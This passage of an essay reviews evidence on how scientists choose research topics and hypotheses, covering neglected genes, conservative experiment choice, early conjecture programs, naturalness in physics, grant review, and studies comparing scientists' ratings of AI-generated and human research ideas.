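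Nuclear receptors, proteins that turn genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules, help separate the two. Scientists discovered about 30 receptors of unknown function in the mid-1990s. Companies tried to find a chemical probe, a compound that activates or blocks the protein, for each of them but succeeded for only some. By 2009, according to Isserlin and colleagues, good probes were on sale for the 19 most-studied of the 48 receptors in the family but for only two of the other 29. Interest in a receptor rose about the time its probe appeared.

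This is the closest the record on genes comes to an experiment, because the companies did not start with the receptors that academics liked best. It is imperfect, because a receptor that readily binds a probe may also be a better drug target, which would be a good reason to study it. Ion channels, which let charged particles into and out of cells, had few specific probes, and researchers' attention to them followed links to disease more closely. Even so, the top tenth of the channels drew half the research.

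Aled Edwards, who led the work on kinases and receptors, told The Scientist that projects to make the first tool for studying a protein are hard to justify because scientists usually justify a project by the protein's importance, which nobody can demonstrate before the protein has been studied. A laboratory that picks the gene with a ready-made probe may be following Peirce's advice to run the quick test first. If every laboratory does so, nobody makes probes for the other genes, and testing those genes stays slow.

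Isserlin and colleagues also blame grant panels, which want preliminary results and are quick to call work on an unknown protein a "fishing expedition". This is probably part of the cause, but Stoeger and colleagues found that research funded by NIH exploratory grants, which need no preliminary data, was just as concentrated as the rest of the literature, with about half the publications on 5% of genes. Either applicants had settled on familiar genes before any panel saw their proposals, or the panels favoured such genes for other reasons.

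Stoeger and colleagues reported that junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead a laboratory. Most of that disadvantage disappeared for those who worked on moderately popular genes. Yet Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations. Both findings can be true because citation counts leave out projects that never produce a paper, such as a student's three years of work on an obscure gene that yields nothing.

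Some neglect may also be sensible. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* describes the understudied genes as evolutionarily younger, less tightly preserved by natural selection and active in fewer tissues. Such genes are harder to study in mice or flies, and some may matter less. But difficulty cannot explain all of the neglect. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper, and that databases already held information that could guide an experiment for 83% of those genes.

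None of these studies measured appeal directly. They show that familiarity predicts attention better than known medical importance does, and that tools explain a good part of this. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to taste, partly because a scientist who has worked on a gene for ten years has the tools and expertise to study it as well as a fondness for it.

### Safe experiments

Scientists show the same caution when they choose experiments. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues treated biomedical knowledge as a network in which two molecules are linked if a paper has reported on both together. They analysed millions of articles from 30 years and found that scientists mostly explored close to molecules that were already central in the network.

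*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a companion paper by three of the same researchers, found that 85.8% of the reported relationships repeated a known link, 12.4% were new links between chemicals already in the network, and 1.8% brought in a new chemical. The ratio of unexplored to known links rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008, yet the mix of strategies hardly changed.

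Some of the repeats are useful, since science needs replication. The count also misses some of the risks scientists took, because adventurous experiments fail more often and failures tend to go unpublished. Ball adds, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, that discovering how a known drug works is valuable but may not create a new link.

To find out how much this caution slowed discovery, Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing experiments. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they tried thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and compared how many experiments each needed to uncover the network. Staying close to well-known molecules worked well in a young field, where many nearby links were still undiscovered, but it was slow in a mature one. The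 efficient strategies took more risks as the field aged, while real scientists took fewer. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery in the simulation, because it saved others from repeating them.

The direction of the result is more believable than any particular speed-up, because a network built from publications contains only links that somebody looked for and found. A simulated search of that network cannot show whether a neglected region was empty or richer than anyone thought.

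A simulation of drug development has a similar limit. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) modeled current practice, in which developers prefer proteins that earlier drugs have targeted, and this model reached 1,121 targets. A search that moved through the network of interacting proteins reached 4,055. The journal version reports that developers currently try only about 21 new targets a year, and that one protein served as a target for 175 drugs. Reaching more proteins is only useful if some of them lead to better medicines, and a developer who returns to a proven target has a sound reason to expect better odds of success.

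### Two early conjecture machines

Scientists had to choose among machine-assisted conjectures long before today's AI systems. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, realised that two groups of specialists could each know half of a discovery without reading the other's papers. If one group's papers link A to B and the other's link B to C, then A may affect C, even if nobody has written about the two together. Later researchers call this the ABC model, and *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* uses a version of it to measure how long such discoveries take.

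In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. One was that magnesium acts as a natural calcium blocker, and drugs that block calcium can prevent some migraines. Another was that magnesium can suppress a wave of electrical silence in the brain that neurologists associated with migraine. Clinicians tested magnesium in the following years, with mixed results. In 1996 Peikert and colleagues reported that attacks fell by about 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo, while a trial by Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit. US neurologists' guidelines later rated magnesium "probably effective" for prevention.

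It is hard to know how much credit Swanson's paper deserves, because some doctors already suspected a connection. The idea was also easy to take up, since magnesium is cheap and fairly safe and Swanson had suggested several plausible mechanisms. He found these links through literature searches and extensive reading. He and Neil Smalheiser later built Arrowsmith, a program that listed possible B terms between two literatures, but users still had to decide which terms were interesting. Researchers who built later systems often tested them by checking whether they could rediscover the magnesium link, but a program can pass that test even if the rest of its list is worthless.

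Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston began in the mid-1980s, made conjectures about graphs (sets of points joined by lines). It computed various quantities for each graph in a stored collection and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. This method produces far too many statements, most of them dull. One of the program's filters, the Dalmatian heuristic, kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. The filter crudely measures what a conjecture adds, regardless of whether anyone would find it attractive.

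Human taste came in at the next step. Fajtlowicz circulated the surviving conjectures in a list called *Written on the Wall*, and mathematicians worked on the ones they liked. In 1988, Fan Chung proved the conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Both quantities were already familiar to graph theorists, and the statement fits on one line. A year later, Noga Alon and Paul Seymour refuted another conjecture, which a mathematician had already proposed in the 1970s. In that conjecture, the number of colours needed to give every pair of joined points different colours never exceeds the rank of the table recording the graph's lines. Their counterexample needs 32 colours and has rank 29.

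Graffiti's conjectures led to more than 60 papers. Anyone with a computer could search for a counterexample to a conjecture, and a single one was enough to refute it. Swanson's hypotheses could not be checked this way. But nobody took a random sample of the conjectures that attracted no interest and worked equally hard on those, so it is impossible to tell from Graffiti's record how well mathematicians chose which conjectures to work on.

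### Naturalness and supersymmetry

Physicists have used an aesthetic criterion to guide some very expensive choices. They call a theory natural if it does not depend on large, unrelated quantities cancelling almost perfectly. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to depend on such a cancellation. If the known laws still held at energies up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes strong, quantum effects would push the square of the Higgs mass towards (10¹⁹ GeV)². The measured mass is about 10² GeV, so its square is smaller by a factor of 10³⁴. To produce the measured value, two quantities with no known connection would have to agree to about 34 digits.

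Supersymmetry removes the coincidence by giving every known particle a heavier partner whose effect on the Higgs mass has the opposite sign. The cancellation is natural only if the partners are not too heavy, and many physicists expected some of them to weigh around 1,000 GeV or less. The Large Hadron Collider could reach that range. Its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no partners, and they have since ruled out many versions of the theory in which the gluon's partner is lighter than about 2,000 GeV.

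The preference had a track record, as we would expect from McAllister's account of scientific taste. In 1974, Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used a related argument to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experimenters found it. Defenders such as Gian Giudice, a theorist at CERN, which runs the collider, could also point to older cases in which a new particle had removed an apparent coincidence, though physicists recognised the pattern in those cases only afterwards. Supersymmetry was also attractive because it offered a candidate for dark matter and made the strengths of three forces meet at high energy.

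Critics answer that naturalness was never a claim about probability. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that nobody knows how likely different values of nature's constants are, so calling one of them improbable has no clear meaning. The energy of empty space is another problem for naturalness, since it is far smaller than estimates based on naturalness and physicists have found no accepted mechanism to explain why.

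The collider was worth building regardless of taste, because physicists had strong reasons to expect either the Higgs boson or something else in its place. Searches for supersymmetry used collisions that they needed anyway. The preference for naturalness was also testable, and it lost ground when the results came in. By 2017, Giudice himself was writing of a "post-naturalness era". More likely, the preference took up theorists' time and kept attention from less fashionable ideas.

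Expectations also affect which collisions the experiments keep. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second in the two largest detectors, which can save full records of only a few thousand crossings a second. Automatic filters mostly keep crossings with very energetic particles or missing energy, which suits searches for the Higgs boson and heavy new particles. A light or slow-decaying particle could leave traces that the filters discard. Experimenters have added filters for unusual signals and also save a small random sample of crossings, but that sample, like the quota of random rejects described earlier, is likely to miss rare cases.

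### Whether grant reviewers choose well

The best evidence that experts can pick promising research comes from grants. Economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that a score ten percentile points worse was associated with a 19% lower chance of a high-impact publication and a 14% lower chance of a patent. The relationship held after the economists controlled for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding well-known applicants. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved, concluded that reviewers do, on average, have some ability to judge research.

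Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, disputed what this means for actual funding decisions. Many of the older grants had scores worse than the 20th percentile, which the NIH now seldom funds. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

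The two results are compatible. Within the top group, each additional percentile point was still associated with about 9.6 fewer citations, so grants scoring 5 averaged roughly 96 more than grants scoring 15, a large difference given that half the grants received fewer than 128. But individual results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one grant. A funder choosing thousands of grants may gain from following the scores, even though an applicant who misses the cut by two points might well have done as well as one who was funded.

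Some of the 9.6 may be an artefact. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the scores of funded grants improved because competition increased. This would make scores look more predictive than they are. Li and Agha's main comparisons avoid the problem because they are between grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year.

Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones and can recognise the very best, those with scores of 2 or better. But they suggest that reviewers only identify the top fifth, and that the agency choose among all of those applications by lottery or according to its own priorities. They argue this at greater length in *Research Funding*, which also cites two smaller NIH studies that found no relationship between score and output. The low correlation within the top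 fifth probably understates reviewers' judgment over all applications, just as a laboratory underestimates its taste if it looks only at the candidates it tested.

Citations are also an awkward measure of success, because the people who cite a paper belong to the same field as the people who reviewed the proposal and probably share many of their tastes. If both groups favour familiar genes, reviewers' scores will predict citations even when a different proposal would have taught the field more.

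### The missing outcomes

Sometimes a neglected gene turns out to matter. Stoeger and colleagues describe *C1orf106*, which had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It was often among the hits in large experiments, but nobody followed it up until shortly before their paper, when researchers found that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Richardson and colleagues used an early version of a tool for finding understudied genes to pick out *Sfpq*, which cells need to copy long genes. This led them to propose that long genes become less active as animals age. They published evidence for this from several species in December 2022. Two other groups published the same finding within three months.

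The researchers chose these examples because they worked out, and in the second case other scientists were close to the answer anyway. Neither example shows how often a randomly chosen neglected gene would be worth studying. The publication record cannot provide that rate because of the selective-labels problem. The COVID-19 paper acknowledges this, stating that the importance of individual genes to the disease could not yet be assessed.

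Counting more papers will reveal little about how many ignored genes are valuable, because the counts would look nearly the same whether the share was 10% or 0.1%. Richardson and colleagues propose a controlled trial in which abstracts would name some flagged genes at random, to show whether being named brings a gene more attention. To learn how many ignored genes are valuable, somebody would still have to do laboratory experiments on genes that nobody had picked, as chemists have done with randomly chosen reactions.

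## What scientists prefer when shown machine hypotheses

Published papers reflect scientists' taste, but also other influences, such as which tools they can buy and what funders will support. Surveys isolate taste better, because researchers can show scientists a set of hypotheses and ask which they would pursue. Nobody then tests the hypotheses, so these surveys don't show whether the ones scientists prefer do better when tested.

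Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such survey in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model summarised the puzzle behind each paper and its background, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. The team then asked 26 language models to propose new hypotheses from these summaries.

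One of their examples concerns small loans to groups of poor borrowers, in which every member is responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why these borrowers repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that members watch and put pressure on one another. A model would be given the puzzle but not the human hypothesis.

Each author received five machine hypotheses about their own paper, which the team had picked to differ as much as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability that it was true. After seeing all five, the author also rated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. The team invited about 112,000 scientists, and 6,749 took part. Of these, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings, one set per hypothesis. Those who answered resembled those who didn't in career length, publications,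 citations and previous use of AI, but they may have differed in their attitude to AI, which the team could not observe in people who never replied.

### Comparing scientists with themselves

Some people give high ratings to everything. If generous raters also happened to work on topics where models come up with human-sounding ideas, the pooled data would link resemblance to willingness even if no individual scientist preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues therefore compared each rating with the same scientist's average. In simplified form, their model is

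willingness = a × (probability − own average) + b × (feasibility − own average) + c × (novelty − own average) + d × (resemblance − own average) + terms for the scientist.

Resemblance here is a computed score for how close a machine hypothesis is in meaning to the author's own. A score of 1 means the two are practically the same, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The table shows how much more willing a scientist was to pursue one hypothesis than another when the two differed in only one respect.

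| Difference between two hypotheses | Difference in willingness (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Rated one point more probable | +0.31 |
| Rated one point more feasible | +0.13 |
| Rated one point more novel | +0.12 |
| Resemblance to the scientist's own hypothesis higher by 0.2 | +0.26 |

Bao and colleagues call resemblance to the scientist's own hypothesis the strongest single driver of adoption, though the coefficients alone do not establish that. The coefficient for resemblance, 1.28, is far larger than the others, but it describes a full unit of resemblance, roughly the difference between an unrelated hypothesis and an identical one, while the others describe one point on a nine-point scale. A hypothesis gains as much from being about 0.24 closer to the scientist's own as from one extra point of probability. Whether resemblance or probability matters more in practice depends on how much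 the five hypotheses for a paper differ in resemblance.

The clearer effect comes from the weight on probability, which favors safer hypotheses. Suppose a scientist rates one hypothesis 8 for probability and 3 for novelty, and another 4 for probability and 8 for novelty. The first gains about 1.2 points of willingness from its higher probability, while the second gains only 0.6 from its higher novelty, so the scientist prefers the first. The unfamiliar antifungal in the kidney example would often be passed over for this reason.

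Preferring probable hypotheses can be sensible, since a test's value depends partly on its chance of success. However, the survey's guide said to give a 9 for probability to a hypothesis that is very likely to be true even without testing. If a scientist gives a 9 and is right, the test will mostly confirm what they already believe. It may still give the scientist a publishable result, but the field would often learn more from a test whose outcome was in doubt.

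### Is a liking for resemblance a bias?

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but were more willing to pursue them, partly because they also rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true. Combining the published coefficients gives a rough estimate of these effects. A hypothesis that is closer by 0.2 gains about 0.27 points of willingness through higher ratings for probability and feasibility and loses about 0.08 through a lower rating for novelty, for a net gain of roughly 0.20. The 0.26 in the table is in addition to this, so a little over half of the preference for resemblance remains after accounting for the scientist's ratings of the hypothesis.

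The first part looks like expertise, because these authors had already studied the question and usually had data on it. If their own hypothesis held up, they had good reason to think a similar one was true. They also knew from running their own experiment that a similar experiment could work.

The remainder is harder to interpret. The feasibility rating covered whether an experiment could test the hypothesis at all, not how cheaply this laboratory could do it, so the remainder would include any savings from equipment and skills the laboratory already had. It would also include any error in the ratings, because a scientist who hastily rates probability as 6 may not capture everything they know about a hypothesis.

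However, the author's earlier work also reduces the value of testing a closely related idea. Peirce's point about diminishing returns applies here, as does the simulation by Rzhetsky and colleagues in which staying close to well-known molecules slowed discovery in mature fields. Scientists may also simply be fond of their own ideas.

Bao and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, because only a paper's author rated the hypotheses about it. A study could separate them by having two laboratories with similar equipment and knowledge rate the hypotheses about each other's papers as well as their own. If both laboratories preferred the hypotheses closest to the original paper, cost or plausibility would be the likely reason. If only the laboratory that wrote the paper did, attachment would be a better explanation.

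### Close to home, but not popular

A smaller survey found a similar preference. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) presents SciMuse, a system that draws on a map of about 123,000 scientific concepts and the papers that mention them together. SciMuse uses a language model to propose a joint project for two researchers based on their recent papers. The leaders of 110 research groups at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, rated 4,451 proposals from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, though a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

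Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought, separate from whether it is important or practical. Their ratings therefore measure salience more closely than Bao and colleagues' question about writing a new paper does.

Raters' interest fell as the proposed partner's field became more distant from their own. Because the rater was always one of the two researchers, a more distant partner also meant a project further from the rater's own work. Gu and Krenn note that they therefore cannot tell whether raters disliked crossing disciplines or preferred familiar topics.

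By contrast, group leaders tended to find a project less interesting if it used a popular concept from their own work, meaning one that appeared in many papers alongside many other concepts. Proposals built on pairs of concepts that a program predicted would attract citations received an average interest rating of 2.35, against 2.45 for random pairs, although that gap could be due to chance. Projects that used the most connected concepts may have rated lower because those concepts are broad and lead to vague proposals. Still, scientists who study genes have focused on ones that were already popular. The difference between these findings suggests that tools and funding may hold scientists to popular topics more than taste does, but the evidence is weak because rating a project takes a minute and carrying one out can take years.

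Group leaders also gave low ratings to human ideas. Gu and Krenn asked seven experienced PhD students to write similar proposals, each in ten minutes and without the internet. Six group leaders in physics-related fields then rated 148 of these alongside machine proposals without knowing which were which. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, those from the older model GPT-4 2.50, and those from GPT-5.2 2.58. These differences are too small to mean much with so few raters. Scientists normally take longer than ten minutes to develop a project, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people's best ideas would rate. The low ratings do suggest that group leaders are hard to interest in any quick proposal from a stranger.

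### Seniority and field

In Bao and colleagues' survey, senior scientists were slightly less willing than junior ones to pursue the machine hypotheses. The difference between the least-cited and the most-cited scientists in a field was only 0.16 points on the nine-point scale. Both groups gave similar ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, so the senior scientists did not think the hypotheses were worse. Some may have had better projects waiting, which would make it reasonable to turn down an outside idea.

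Most of this effect came from social science, where the gap between the least and most cited was about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.1 in medicine and less in biology and chemistry. Medical scientists were the most receptive overall, but the differences between fields disappeared among the most junior scientists.

The raters knew the hypotheses came from AI. The survey included none from other people for comparison, so senior social scientists might have been just as unenthusiastic about a colleague's suggestion. They also had some reason for caution, since social scientists of all ranks rated the machine hypotheses lower on novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in other fields did.

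Biologists and medical scientists put more weight on probability than social scientists did. An extra point of probability was worth about 0.33 points of willingness for them, compared with 0.27 for social scientists. Bao and colleagues suggest that they do so because failed experiments in the life sciences are expensive. If so, the scientists' caution is consistent with choosing by the value of the test, which takes cost into account.

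### The missing null hypotheses

Scientists can choose only among the hypotheses they see. Bao and colleagues looked for null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another or that two groups do not differ. In the lending example, a null hypothesis would be that pressure from other members does not affect repayment. Evidence for this would be valuable if lenders had designed their loans around that pressure.

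Bao and colleagues trained a program to recognise null hypotheses and ran it on the hypotheses written by scientists and by 26 models. The scientists seldom wrote null hypotheses, and all 26 models wrote them even less often, including those that search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which contains few such claims because null results often go unpublished.

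The gap may be easier to close than this explanation suggests. Bao and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,000 null hypotheses to train their recognition program, so models can write them on request even if they rarely do so unprompted. Writing a useful one is harder, because it requires identifying which effects researchers in a field take for granted.

The recognition program may also be less accurate on real hypotheses than the 99.5% measured in testing. The test used hypotheses that a language model had written to be clearly null or clearly not, and real ones can be more ambiguous. Since the team used the same program on human and machine hypotheses, the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate by itself.

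Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without a null claim had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models, although the timing alone cannot rule out that other changes in what scientists study and publish caused it.

The models' hypotheses also tended to resemble one another, especially those from models that answer without first reasoning through a problem. The team picked the five most distinct hypotheses for each author, which gave scientists more variety than they would have had from asking one such model five times. The study therefore measured preferences among an unusually varied set of hypotheses, though the set still included few null hypotheses.

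### Chemists with 4,000 molecules

Drug companies have long had to choose from thousands of molecules, which is harder than comparing five hypotheses. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) describes how 19 medicinal chemists, who design and improve drug molecules, made such choices. The chemists looked through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for larger drugs, in eight batches of 500 and selected those they would be willing to develop.

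The team then trained models to predict each chemist's selections from 14 kinds of information, such as a fragment's size, its polarity and the arrangement of its rings of atoms. One or two kinds were enough for nearly every chemist. Yet the chemists reported using about eight on average, and the kinds they reported had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices. One chemist named several properties but not size, although size best predicted that chemist's selections.

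The models did not predict every choice, so the chemists may sometimes have used other criteria. A property such as size can also stand in for properties that correlate with it. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), which later tried to learn chemists' preferences from their choices, describes their ability to rank compounds as too subtle for simple rules and scores to capture easily.

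The chemists may have chosen well even if they relied on one or two properties. Kutchukian and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 prediction problems in which two simple rules predicted better than a statistical method that used all the information. The statistical method fitted accidental patterns in the old data that did not recur in new cases. Experts in several fields also use few clues, and differ from novices mainly in which ones they use.

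The chemists' lack of awareness is more worrying, because a chemist who doesn't know that she favours large fragments has no reason to check whether they have led to good results. Asking scientists to write down why they rejected a candidate would still be useful, but this study suggests that their stated reasons would be unreliable. A laboratory could learn more by recording every candidate, chosen or rejected, and looking for patterns in the choices.

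The chemists also disagreed with one another. One accepted 7% of the fragments and another 97%. At least three-quarters of them agreed on only 8% of the fragments, and they rejected most of these. Several paid most attention to ring structure, but some favoured arrangements that others avoided. Lajiness and colleagues (2004) had already found little agreement when chemists removed undesirable compounds from lists that a company was considering for its collection.

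Chemists may disagree without lacking skill. Several different molecules can lead to a drug for the same target, and a chemist may do best with a starting point that suits her own methods. Varied tastes can also help a field cover more of the best candidates, as in the earlier model of ten laboratories. But some of the disagreement arose because individual chemists were inconsistent. When the same fragments appeared again in a later batch, the chemists' new selections matched their old ones with an average score of only 0.52, where 1 means identical. The average score between different chemists was 0.28.

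### Shared taste and noise

Ratings of research ideas are inconsistent too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six came from an AI system. The seventh was a human idea that appeared both times, which the researchers did not know in advance. The two overall ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. On the 0-to-10 scale, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

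Despite the title, the evidence for a drift in one direction is weak. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. Researchers' ratings of any particular idea were unstable, but the relative importance they gave to originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed much the same.

This matters for a system that learns from people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first set of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's rating. That change was uncertain, so the result is better read as a warning about small gains than as proof that the tuning failed.

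Even a perfectly consistent scientist might have tastes that nobody else shares. Bao and colleagues measured how often reviewers agree, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mainly in computer science. They took pairs of papers to which one set of reviewers had given different scores, and checked whether a second set preferred the same paper. It did so 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The team wanted a human benchmark for AI judges, but the figure also helps to show how much of a rating reflects shared taste.

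If scores follow a bell curve, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. Combined with Zhang and colleagues' reliability of 0.59, this suggests that roughly 34% of the variation in individual ratings reflects opinions that other experts share, about 25% reflects the rater's own lasting taste and strictness, and the remaining 41% is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

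These percentages are only illustrative, because one study used finished papers and the other used early ideas. The 61% probably understates agreement in one respect, because different people reviewed the two papers in a pair and a strict reviewer could make the better paper look worse. But it may overstate agreement about hypotheses, since conference reviewers can see the results.

On these figures, one expert's rating would correlate at about 0.58 with the average rating of a very large panel, and the average of five experts' ratings would correlate at about 0.85. Averaging the ratings of a small panel can therefore remove much of the noise. It can also reduce the effect of each scientist's preference for hypotheses that resemble their own, if the members have different ideas. A preference that most members share would remain in a panel of any size, such as the preference for probable hypotheses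 over novel ones among the scientists Bao and colleagues studied.

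## Whether the preferred hypotheses do better when tested

A few teams have tested both the candidates people favour and those they would pass over. They did this by running randomly chosen experiments, randomly assigning ideas to researchers, or testing molecules from every part of a ranking.

### Popular and unpopular reagents

Chemists can grow some crystals by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that shapes the crystal. A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines, but 70 of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested whether the popular amines work better than the others.

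They took 55 amines that were easy to buy and cost about the same: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that appeared in no published structure. For each amine they ran about ten reactions, 548 in all, and set the acidity and the amount of amine at random. The students who ran the reactions and scored the results did not know which amines were popular. They counted a reaction as successful if it gave a crystal large enough for the X-ray analysis that journals require.

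Of the 27 popular amines, 17 (63%) produced at least one such crystal, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). Chance could easily produce that difference. With so few amines tested, the popular ones might actually have a success rate up to 12 percentage points higher than the others, but even that would not explain why a sixth of the amines account for four-fifths of the structures.

The chemists' choice of reaction conditions looks more sensible. In three years of earlier notebooks, covering 557 reactions, students had worked almost entirely at pH 8, following the first published recipe. Reactions at higher pH succeeded more often, and pH 8 was near the top of the range that Jia and colleagues tried. But the random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, so the students could have explored much more.

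Narrow habits also affect programs that learn from chemists' records. Jia and colleagues trained some models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random ones, then tested them on 110 new reactions with unfamiliar amines. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random choices was right 79% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, since 69 of the 110 reactions failed. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions, 16 of which succeeded. The model trained on human choices had predicted that all 23 would fail.

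The test reactions also had random conditions, which gave the model trained on random data an advantage. A further test favoured the human data. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the team ran ten of these reactions per model for each amine. The model trained on human choices was right about 16 of 20, and the other about 12 of 20. But the model trained on human choices made such predictions for only those two amines, while the model trained on random reactions made them for eight, and at least one of the reactions worked for each of the other six. On this small sample, learning from human choices made a model reliable over a narrow range and too likely to predict failure outside it.

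The experiments were random only within limits that chemists had set. Jia and colleagues kept to a known recipe, left out impossible conditions and centred their random values on the published ones. The experiments therefore did little to test whether chemists know which reactions are possible. The result suggests that, among possible reactions, choosing popular amines does not make a crystal more likely. Popular amines might still lead to more useful materials, but the team did not measure usefulness.

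A popular choice is not always overused. Jia and colleagues cite a study of protein crystals in which polyethylene glycol, a common additive, appeared in only 36% of database entries even though its success rate was 59%. Crystallographers who tried other additives for variety may have wasted tests.

### Molecules picked by eye

Drug researchers often rank molecules by docking, in which a program tries to fit each molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2019) docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on nerve cells. They then had 549 molecules made and tested, including many from the middle and bottom of the ranking.

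About 24% of the highest-scoring molecules bound to the receptor. The hit rate fell to 12% in the middle of the ranking and to zero near the bottom. From these hit rates, the team estimated that the library contained about 453,000 active molecules, or roughly one in 300. A molecule from the top of the ranking was thus about seventy times as likely to be a hit as one chosen at random. The team could measure this only because it also tested molecules that it expected to fail.

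Lyu and colleagues also compared the score with their own judgment. From the thousand top-ranked groups of similar molecules, they picked 124 molecules that seemed likely to fit the pocket well, in a variety of ways, without bending into a strained shape. They picked another 114 from the same ranks by score alone. The hit rate was about 24% for both sets.

However, the molecules picked by eye tended to bind more tightly. Among the hits, 44% of the human picks worked at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 27% of those picked by score. The most potent molecule in the study was a human pick, active at 180 picomolar, which is more than 5,000 times below that threshold. Tight binding makes a molecule a better starting point for a drug, so a laboratory that looked only at hit rates would have missed the benefit of human judgment.

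The evidence for that benefit is weak. The percentages imply that about 13 of the 30 hits among the human picks were tight binders, compared with 7 of the 27 among the score's picks, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit is still plausible, because the researchers could see problems such as strain that the score handled badly. They also judged only molecules that the program had already ranked near the top, not the other 138 million, which were too many for anyone to look through.

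### Research ideas assigned by lot

Measuring whether a molecule binds is easier than measuring whether a research idea is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined ideas from an earlier study in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. In that study, researchers and an AI agent proposed new methods of prompting, or wording the instructions given to a language model. Expert reviewers rated the agent's ideas higher than the researchers'.

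For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They named the topics they knew, and each received a randomly chosen idea from one of them. The AI agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote up the results in short papers. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

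The lottery solves two problems. If the researchers had chosen their own ideas, the dull-looking ones would have had no results, which is the selective-labels problem again. They might also have worked harder on the ideas they liked, which would have made their judgment look better than it was.

The table gives the ideas' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, as proposals and as finished projects. The correlations show whether the ideas that scored well as proposals also scored well when finished.

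| Measure | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

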